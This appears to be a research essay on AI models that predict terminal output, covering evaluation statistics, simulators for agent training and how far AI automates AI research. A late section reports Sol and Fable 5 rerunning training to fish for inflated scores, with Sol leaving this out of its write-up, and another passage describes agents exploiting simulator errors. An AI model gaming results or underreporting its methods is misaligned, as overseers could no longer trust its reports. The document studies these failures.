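Language models used as judges can favor a certain style of answer regardless of its accuracy. The terminal scores show no sign that GPT-5.2 favors other OpenAI models, since GPT-5.4 came seventh of the 16 models in the Qwen Team's comparison. Any such bias would have helped Sol and made it harder for Li to win.

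A more serious concern is that a model may have trained on the judge's preferences. The Qwen Team's own scores are harder to interpret because its models trained on those preferences as well as on the material being tested. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Sol was not trained on the judge's preferences. It is unknown whether Li's model was.

A judge's taste affects the score less when the judge compares the real and predicted outputs directly. When the Qwen Team had all three candidate judges score every model, their rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. That is good evidence for the broad ranking but weaker evidence for the order of any two neighboring models. With 16 models, swapping one adjacent pair lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.997. A correlation of 0.92 therefore allows several changes of order, and a narrow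 lead over Sol could disappear under another judge.

The obvious remedy is to have judges from two or three companies score both models' predictions without seeing the models' names. Checks run by a program, like those in the Qwen Team's training, need no judge, and the team found that such checks supported its main results. People could also read a sample of the items the judges disagree on.

### A three-point lead

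Suppose both models answer the same 200 terminal items and Li's model averages 3 points higher than Sol. These figures are invented because the real margin is not public, but they are typical of tests this size.

The right way to analyse the result is to subtract Sol's score from the other model's on each item and study the 200 differences. Some items are hard for every model, and subtracting removes most of that shared difficulty. The differences will still vary a good deal. Li's model might win one item by 40 points and lose the next by 20. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 25 points. The standard error, which estimates how far the average would move if the testers drew a new set of items, is

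$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 1.8$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of items. The lead is 3 divided by 1.8, or about 1.7 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 6.5 points. The most likely reading is that Li's model is better, but the data are also compatible with Sol being very slightly ahead.

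The assumed spread is realistic. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, the differences between Sol with Trace2Env and Sol alone have a standard deviation of about 22, judging by the standard error of 1.17 on 354 items.

Pairing the items greatly affects the conclusion. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 30 and the two models had answered separate sets of 200 items, the standard error would be 3.0 and the same lead would be only one standard error. To judge the margin, others would need Induction Labs to publish item-by-item scores, or at least the standard error of the differences.

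Adding items reduces the standard error, but slowly. With the same spread, a 3-point lead would reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors at about 267 items. On a test with 354 items, the size of the original terminal part, it would be about 2.3 standard errors.

This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of items. A model sampled at a temperature above zero may give a different prediction each time, and the judge's ratings may vary too. Averaging several runs reduces both kinds of variation.

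Reporting only the best of several results makes a lead more likely to appear by chance. If Li's model and Sol were equally good, a single test would show a lead of at least 1.7 standard errors about 4.5% of the time. If the developers tested ten versions saved during training and the results were independent, the chance that at least one showed such a lead would be about 37%. Versions from a single training run resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 4.5%. The usual protection is to choose the version on a separate set of practice items and run the final test once.

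### Five steps from one session

The standard error of 1.8 also assumes that the 200 items are independent, but items from the same session are not. They share a disk, a set of programs and a task, and the later items include the earlier outputs in their history. Suppose a session mostly uses an unusual database program, and only Li's model has learned how that program lays out its results. It may win all five items from that session, which would count as five separate wins even though they all depend on the same piece of knowledge.

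If the 200 items came from 40 sessions of five items each, and the five differences within each session were identical, the test would contain only 40 independent observations. The standard error would be $25/\sqrt{40}$, or about 4.0, and the 3-point lead would be less than one standard error.

Real sessions fall between that extreme and complete independence. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by

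$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between differences from the same session. With five items per session and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.34. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.4, and the lead falls from 1.7 standard errors to 1.3. The 200 items then carry about as much information as 111 independent ones.

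*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* deals with the problem by resampling whole sessions. A program draws 76 sessions at random from the 76 available, allowing repeats, and computes the average difference between the two systems. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Sol scored 9.66 points higher with Trace2Env than alone, with an interval of 7.18 to 12.15. That interval is about 8% wider than one that treats the items as independent. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two methods gave intervals of almost the same width.

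Dependence within sessions was therefore a minor problem in those comparisons. It could be larger between two unrelated models, which are more likely to differ in how well they have learned a whole program or type of task. Resampling by session takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, and a test of Li's model should report the number of sessions as well as the number of items. The resampling should also keep together sessions that share a task or a starting disk.

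## Using a terminal predictor to build better agents

A terminal predictor is of limited use by itself, since anyone with a computer can run `ls -l notes` and read the real listing. Much of its value depends on whether it can help build better agents. Induction Labs does not appear to have reported that its model does this. Other researchers have tried using predictors as simulators for agents to practise in, as a stage in an agent's own training, and as a check on a command before it runs.

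### Practising on predicted output

In a simulator, the predictor takes the place of the real machine:

1. The experimenter gives the agent a task, such as making the shopping list, and gives the predictor a description of the starting machine.
2. The agent types a command, and the predictor writes the output. No command actually runs.
3. The command and the predicted output join the history, and the agent types its next command.
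4. At the end, a judge, usually another language model, reads the session and decides whether the agent succeeded. There are no real files to inspect.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the choices in successful sessions more likely.

Free exploration can therefore supply the simulator's training data, but practice inside the simulator still needs tasks and a judge.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles scheduling, email, coding and files. They made 4,000 simulated environments from a small set of real sessions and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them. They compared two simulators: the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model and Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no world-model training.

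| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| After practice with Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| After practice with Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The better predictor was also the better simulator. Qwen3.6-Plus scored about 8 points lower on AgentWorldBench overall. But two simulators are too few to show how much a smaller lead in prediction would help.

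The team compared training an agent with simulated and live web search, using WideSearch, a test in which the agent fills in a table with facts from the web. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent's score rose from 34.0% to 50.3% with simulated search and to 45.6% with a live search engine. The simulator invented all its facts, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. It was also instructed to keep full answers out of the search snippets, so the agent had to open pages. Page openings rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per session in the simulator but fell to 1.5 with live search, where the snippets often contained enough information. Simulated search probably worked better because it was harder in a useful way, not because it was realistic. A live search engine with shortened snippets might have produced some of the same gain.

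Results with software tools also depended on such instructions. Practice in a plain simulation lowered the agent's Tool Decathlon score from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised its MCPMark score from 21.5 to 24.6. When the simulator received a summary of the hidden state and instructions to inject errors or withhold results, the scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8.

None of these experiments trained an agent in a simulated terminal, but the team's sample instructions show how a simulator could help. They describe a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large package downloads normally and then fails to unpack. An experimenter could reproduce this on a real machine with a small disk, but adding a new fault to a simulator only requires writing another paragraph of instructions.

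### Twenty correct steps in a row

Unlike a model taking AgentWorldBench, a simulator has to build on its own earlier predictions, so its mistakes can accumulate. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ correct steps in a row is

$$P(n) = p^n$$

At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of 20 correct steps is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, and at 95% it is about 36%. The OpenClaw sessions could last 50 turns, where the chances fall to about 36% and 8%. A 90% chance of 20 correct steps would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

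The formula can be too optimistic, because one mistake often causes others. If the predictor shows an empty folder after `echo` has created `list.txt`, the agent may write the file again. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because some mistakes, such as a wrong timestamp, rarely affect what follows.

Yixia Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured the combined effect in text environments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sessions by GPT-4o, had seven agents attempt tasks inside that model, and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start.

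| Environment | Exact next-step predictions | Success working for real | Success on replay | Average consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Science laboratory | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| Shopping website | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In the text adventure, the model would make 20 exact predictions in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, yet the agents kept most of their success in the replay. The game can describe the same situation in several ways, which is why many inexact predictions did no harm. The shopping website was harder because the model had to invent search results. When the simulation began with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In a terminal, the closest equivalent would be to list and read the relevant files on a real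 machine, then simulate from there.

A simulator also needs training data from agents of different abilities. Li and colleagues trained one world model on 4,000 science-laboratory sessions by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. With the mixed data, the consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied none of the data. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for agents that had supplied no data, but fell from 0.81 to 0.79 for those that had. An agent that needs practice will make clumsy choices that skilled sessions leave out. Free exploration of a terminal could supply examples of those choices, though the mixed data in this study came from agents with tasks.

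The environments also needed different amounts of data. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 sessions in the three games and about 70,000 on the shopping website. In a fifth environment, where the model predicts the replies of many software tools, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples. A terminal can run thousands of programs, so it is probably one of the environments that need more data.

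### When an agent learns the simulator's mistakes

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a program that fails its tests, and the predictor tends to predict that commands succeed. The agent types `fix-tests --all`, which doesn't exist. A real terminal would return a "command not found" error, but the predictor outputs "12 tests passed". The judge accepts this, and reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to use the same command next time. After enough rounds, the agent may stop debugging while its success rate in the simulator keeps rising.

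Agents can appear more successful in a simulator than they really are, even if they weren't trained in it. In the text adventure, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator, but only 69% of them when its actions were replayed in the real environment. GPT-4-turbo's success rate in the science laboratory fell from 50% to 37%. Training agents on the simulator's results could widen such gaps, because it rewards false successes as much as real ones.

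The remedy is to test the agent on real machines at regular intervals, using tasks it hasn't practised. If its success rate rises in the simulator but not on the real machines, it is probably learning the simulator's mistakes. Replaying its successful simulated sessions on a real machine then shows where the real output first contradicts the prediction. In the example, that would be at `fix-tests`, and the real error message could be added to the predictor's training data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes a similar loop, in which real sessions improve both the agent and the world model. It also treats the agent's real-world performance as the best test of a simulator.

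The Qwen Team tested its agents in real environments, on questions kept out of the simulated practice. The gains in those tests therefore can't have come from exploiting the simulator, although the agents may still have wasted some of their practice exploiting it.

### Simulating a machine that is cheap to run

Yang argues that agents have done best where they can try things quickly and safely, as in games, mathematics and competition programming. A robot, by contrast, has to act in real time, an agent doing machine-learning research may wait days for a model to train, and a scientific experiment can take months. Practicing on a live account could also move someone's money or do other irreversible damage.

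Slow feedback makes reinforcement learning unstable too. By the time a reward arrives, training may have updated the agent many times. Standard methods correct for this with the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If each update made an action 5% more likely, the ratio after 20 updates would be about 2.7. Common methods stop reinforcing a successful action once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2, so the agent would learn nothing about that action from the late reward.

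A real terminal is already cheap to run, and Yang's own list of low-cost environments includes coding. A computer runs `mkdir notes` in milliseconds and always gives the true result, while a predictor has to run a large language model for each command and may still be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol costs 4 cents per prediction, so a 50-command session would cost $2. A small specialist model would be cheaper, but for ordinary commands a real container would probably be cheaper still. The Qwen Team defends simulators for the variety of environments they can imitate and the control they give the experimenter, not for their cost.

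Some terminal commands take a lot of time and computing power, such as those that process a large dataset or train a model. An agent could use a predictor to avoid the wait, but the results of such commands are often the hardest to predict. *Dream-RSI* (Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying stored results from earlier searches for better algorithms and faster code. An agent can then test new search strategies without repeating the evaluations, which substantially reduced the resources needed for discovery in several settings. The replayed results are real, but they cover only what earlier searches tried.

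### Prediction as a first stage of training

An agent can also learn to predict terminal output before it trains on tasks using real machines. This needs no simulator, so for terminals it looks like the more promising use of data like David Li's.

The Qwen Team tested part of this idea by giving an internal 35-billion-parameter model only the reinforcement stage of their world-model training. During this training, the model predicted one output at a time and never chose a command. The team then tested it as an agent, with no further training.

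| Benchmark | Work tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal tasks | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch | Gathering facts online | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Assistant tasks | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | Assistant tasks | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.29 | 71.25 |

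The prediction training included no data from the kinds of environment in the bottom three rows. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is between five and six of the 89 tasks.

The agent's written reasoning suggests how prediction helped. On Terminal-Bench, the share of its explicit predictions that proved correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent expected that changing the mail routing would fix this, and it tried variations until time ran out. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would check its list of known recipients before the routing, so it added the missing addresses and passed.

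The comparison lacks a control model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something other than prediction, so practice at careful reasoning of any kind might have raised some of the scores. The experiment also left out the task training that would normally follow prediction training. Li and colleagues included task training in the household and science games, and agents that had first learned to predict finished with higher success rates. But those agents had received an extra stage of training, which may explain part of the difference.

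### Learning to predict and act together

At Microsoft, Shrivastava and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning in a method called ECHO. Their starting point was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that, like Yu and colleagues' training, compares each attempt with the group's average. The agent attempts each task 16 times, earning 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, and often fewer than 15% of the smallest model's attempts succeeded. But even a failed attempt contains real terminal output, so ECHO trains on that as well:

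$$L_{\text{ECHO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Env}}$$

$L_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the usual loss on what the agent writes, $L_{\text{Env}}$ is its average loss in predicting the terminal's replies, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the prediction loss. The model already computes the probabilities needed for $L_{\text{Env}}$ when it trains on its commands, so the extra term adds very little computation.

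The weight has to be small. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, while 0.1 stalled or harmed the agent's progress. At 0.2, training could collapse into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless, the opposite of the failure in which an explorer seeks out random bytes.

The baseline was GRPO with the same settings but no prediction term. Both versions trained for 500 steps on 8,770 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over several attempts.

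| Starting model | Test | Before | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tasks like those in training | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | Tasks like those in training | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tasks like those in training | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
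| Qwen3-14B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

ECHO roughly doubled two of the Terminal-Bench scores, but both scores started very low. Qwen3-14B went from solving four to five of the 89 tasks to solving nine to ten. The model already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the demonstrations had already covered much of what it would have learned from prediction. These models are small, and the gains may not carry over to an agent as strong as Sol.

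ECHO also improved prediction, cutting Qwen3-14B's loss per token from 0.24 to 0.07 on sessions recorded from another model doing tasks like those in training. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, even though it raised the success rate on such tasks from 35.3% to 60.3%.

Shrivastava and colleagues then continued training their strongest 8-billion-parameter agent on prediction alone, without the task reward. Its success rate on Python scripting tasks rose by 10.0 points from about 11%. It rose by 5.2 points on one set of general terminal tasks but fell by 3.9 on another. All three changes were measured at the best point in each run, and the runs trained only on sessions with valid commands. The researchers suspect that Python's error messages helped because they often show directly what to change, whereas other terminal tasks depend more on state that isn't shown on screen. This is the closest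 published test of whether reward-free terminal experience can improve an agent, but the agent still had tasks to attempt and had already trained with rewards.

### Checking a command before running it

A predictor can also help an agent that has finished training. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a world model as a proxy that an agent can ask what a command would return, or whether a plan is safe. Suppose an agent wants to empty the `notes` folder:

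```
rm -rf notes/*     # deletes what is inside notes
rm -rf notes/ *    # deletes notes and the other visible files here
```

The stray space makes the second command far more destructive, but both commands normally print nothing, so the agent can't tell them apart by predicting their immediate output. It has to predict what `ls` would print afterwards. If the predicted listing is empty, the agent can correct the command before running it on the real machine. Each check starts from the real history, so errors don't build up as they do in a long simulation.

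Li and colleagues tested such a check on the shopping website, where a purchase ends the task. The agent bought an item only if the world model predicted success, and otherwise continued shopping. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it was only 25.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but was only 62% with up to 50. Repeated checks lengthen the history and change the agent's later choices, which may explain why allowing more of them helped less. That world model had also learned to predict whether a task would succeed. A terminal predictor trained on free exploration would not have learned this, so the agent would have to judge success from the predicted output.

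False alarms could be a problem too. Suppose one command in 100 is destructive, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, and an agent that obeyed them all would abandon many safe commands.

When a command affects only the machine it runs on, running it on a copy of that machine would be more reliable than predicting the result. Prediction is more useful for commands that affect other systems, such as those that send an email or change a database on someone else's server. But safety requires confining the explorer to a sealed machine, where it would never see the real results of those commands.

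## How much of the process the model ran itself

Li's experiment bears on whether AI systems could improve AI systems without people. In the full version, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of models builds a better successor. How far the experiment goes in that direction depends on which decisions the model made and which ones people made for it.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A much shorter list of tasks is enough to describe an experiment like Li's.

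| Decision | Who made it in Li's experiment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The environment, including what is on the disk | People, almost certainly | Somebody had to set up the machine before the exploration began |
| The exploration signal, or the instructions used instead | Probably Li | IBTimes UK describes intrinsic discovery as Li's method |
| Each command | The model | IBTimes UK reports that the model chose what to explore |
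| Which data to keep | Unknown | A person, a fixed rule or a model could have filtered the log |
| The training method | Probably Li | Nobody has reported that a model designed it |
| The test | People, almost certainly | Its name suggests a version of a public benchmark |
| When to stop | Unknown | Experimenters usually set a budget in advance |

The model made nearly all of the choices itself. In a run of 10,000 steps, it chooses 10,000 commands, while people may have made only half a dozen choices. But one of those human choices can determine how useful all of the model's choices are. In Levy and colleagues' text game, an explorer with the wrong signal did worse than one that acted at random.

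How much the model chose for itself also depends on the signal. If Li's explorer followed a reward formula, the model picked the commands, but Li had already decided what made a command worth picking. If Li only told a language model to explore, the model made more of that decision itself.

### Models that made other decisions

Ornith-1.5 is a family of open models released in August 2026. According to Ornith (2026), the model proposes its own new tasks, writes the scaffold for each one (the software that organises its work), and produces the attempts used to train it by reinforcement learning. Ornith's models learn to act, so they need goals, which Li's predictor did not need.

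In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained the smaller Luna. Post-training is the stage after general pretraining that develops particular skills and behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's coding platform. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable GPUs (the chips that do the training), launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly.

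Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it to Luna and run it. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. So Sol made choices within an existing training method. Nothing in the published description of the prompt suggests that it decided what Luna should learn or how to test the result.

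It is also unclear whether Sol's run produced the Luna that customers use. In an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI staff whether Sol had only made small changes to a scheduling file and started a run in a controlled environment, separate from Luna's actual post-training. Liu's account fits Sol having done only that limited work, but it doesn't settle whether the run was part of Luna's actual post-training.

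OpenAI also has an internal index of research ability, built from tasks such as debugging research systems, improving training recipes and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI stated in its system card that neither Sol nor the two smaller models in its family reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, although it treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. The index result and the self-improvement finding are compatible, because a model can be much better than its predecessor at well-defined research tasks and still depend on people to define them.

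### Agents that improve world models

*AutoWorldModel-Bench*, a benchmark from August 2026, is the closest thing to a reverse of Li's experiment, in which the model chose the experience and, as far as is known, a person chose the training method. On the benchmark, coding agents do the research on world models and choose the method, while people choose the games and the measure of success. Each agent receives a working starter model and a fixed amount of computing power, and it may change the model's design, its training objective, how it represents the game or how it predicts several steps ahead.

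The benchmark covers eight games. Codex-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the starter model in 63 of 64 sessions. In 91% of sessions, the winning change was substantive, such as a new objective or architecture, rather than an adjustment to a setting like the learning rate.

The conditions helped produce these high success rates. The world models receive the true state of the game as structured data, with every object listed, so they don't have to infer anything from a picture. A terminal predictor never gets the true state. A training run takes minutes, which lets an agent try many ideas. Even a small improvement over a starter model counts as beating it. Beating it 63 times shows that agents can do this kind of work reliably, but not how their results compare with a good researcher's.

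### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made that comparison in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to invent a post-training method. The result is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline to beat, but no internet access.

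Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. A generous reading could put Sol's figure at 35%, but that includes the part of its score that came from a trick and doesn't account for how much its method slowed training. The 15% excludes the trick and compares methods after similar amounts of real time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

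Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in passing in its write-up, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Testing ten saved versions of a terminal predictor and reporting the best inflates the score in the same way, but here the models introduced the problem themselves. This is a strong practical reason not to let a model control two of the seven decisions, the test and the stopping point, when its own work is being judged.

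Models released while Epoch AI was finishing the study had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty for these models was in carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, found a different split between engineering and research. It gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the unpublished papers' own authors, who graded the output, rejected both results.

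The newest figures are a little higher, but they come from smaller problems. Yi and Gosai scored agents on 45 research tasks by how much of the gap they closed between a working baseline and a perfect result. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. A perfect result isn't always possible, so these scores are lower than they would be if measured against the best achievable result. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai attribute the failures partly to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. Still, progress is quick. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9%.

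### Whether the gains could compound

People are slow at writing tasks, recording demonstrations and checking answers, and the supply of screen recordings like those behind Photon-1 is finite. On the optimistic reading of Li's result, an explorer that finds its own useful experience removes these limits. The gains could then compound, because a better model may find more instructive experience, which could be used to train a still better model.

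How much the first part is worth depends on how large the bottleneck was. If collecting data takes a fraction $f$ of the time a project needs, removing that work entirely speeds the project up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

If the work the model runs itself accounts for 80% of the project's time, the project runs five times as fast. At 30%, it runs about 1.4 times as fast, and people spend their time on the other decisions in the table.

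A sceptic could object that Li reported only one round in one unusually convenient environment. A terminal returns results immediately and with little compute, while much of AI research has no comparable feedback. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that recent evidence of agents improving AI comes from narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, and predicting terminal output is a good example of such a task.

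The loop is also incomplete, because Li trained a predictor, but the next round needs an explorer that can choose commands. The Qwen Team found that prediction training alone improved an agent's terminal work, so it might also improve exploration, but nobody has shown this. A better predictor could also make the exploration signal more accurate, so that familiar commands stop earning rewards.

The evidence so far favours the sceptical reading on compounding, but the optimistic reading may still be right about data, at least for environments where a model can get a response as easily as it can from a terminal.

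### Repeated rounds

An experiment could separate the two readings by running the loop several times:

1. Let the starting model explore for a fixed number of steps, train on the result, and test it.
2. Use the improved model as the next explorer, with the same number of steps, the same exploration rule and a new set of machines.
3. Add the new transitions to the training data, train again, test again, and repeat for at least four rounds. Nobody changes anything in between.

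The control group goes through the same rounds with the same amounts of data and computing, but the original model does all the exploring. Without this control, a rising score might only mean that more data helps. In one of Güzel and colleagues' comparisons, for example, extra training alone accounted for most of PROWL's improvement.

Write $S_k$ for the test score after round $k$. The quantity to watch is the lead of the improving explorer over the frozen one:

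$$G_k = S_k^{\text{improving}} - S_k^{\text{frozen}}$$

The scores below are invented and assume a starting score of 50.

| Round | Frozen explorer | Improving explorer, gains fade | Improving explorer, gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 56 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 57 | 59 | 63 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 69 |

With the frozen explorer, each round gains half as much as the one before, so the total gain can't exceed $4/(1 - 0.5) = 8$ points. If the gains fade, the improving explorer takes a 2-point lead and keeps it. If they compound, its lead grows from 2 points to 6 and then 11.5.

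Li's published result corresponds to the top row, where every column is the same. Two rounds wouldn't be enough either. They could show that a better model explores better, but both versions of the improving explorer score 58. On a 200-item test, a 2-point lead would also be hard to distinguish from chance, while an 11.5-point lead would be easy to detect.

If all the rounds use similar machines, the explorer may run out of things to discover, and the gains will fade even if better models do explore better. Scores also flatten as they approach the top of a test, so the later rounds need harder items, which should be new each time. The experimenters should run each group several times and report every run.

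A third group would show how much people still contribute. In this group the improving model explores, but between rounds researchers may change the exploration signal, the starting disks and the rule for filtering data. If it scores about the same as the group left alone, the process needs little from people once it is set up. If it scores much higher, self-chosen experience has shifted the human bottleneck from supplying data to deciding how the model should look for it.
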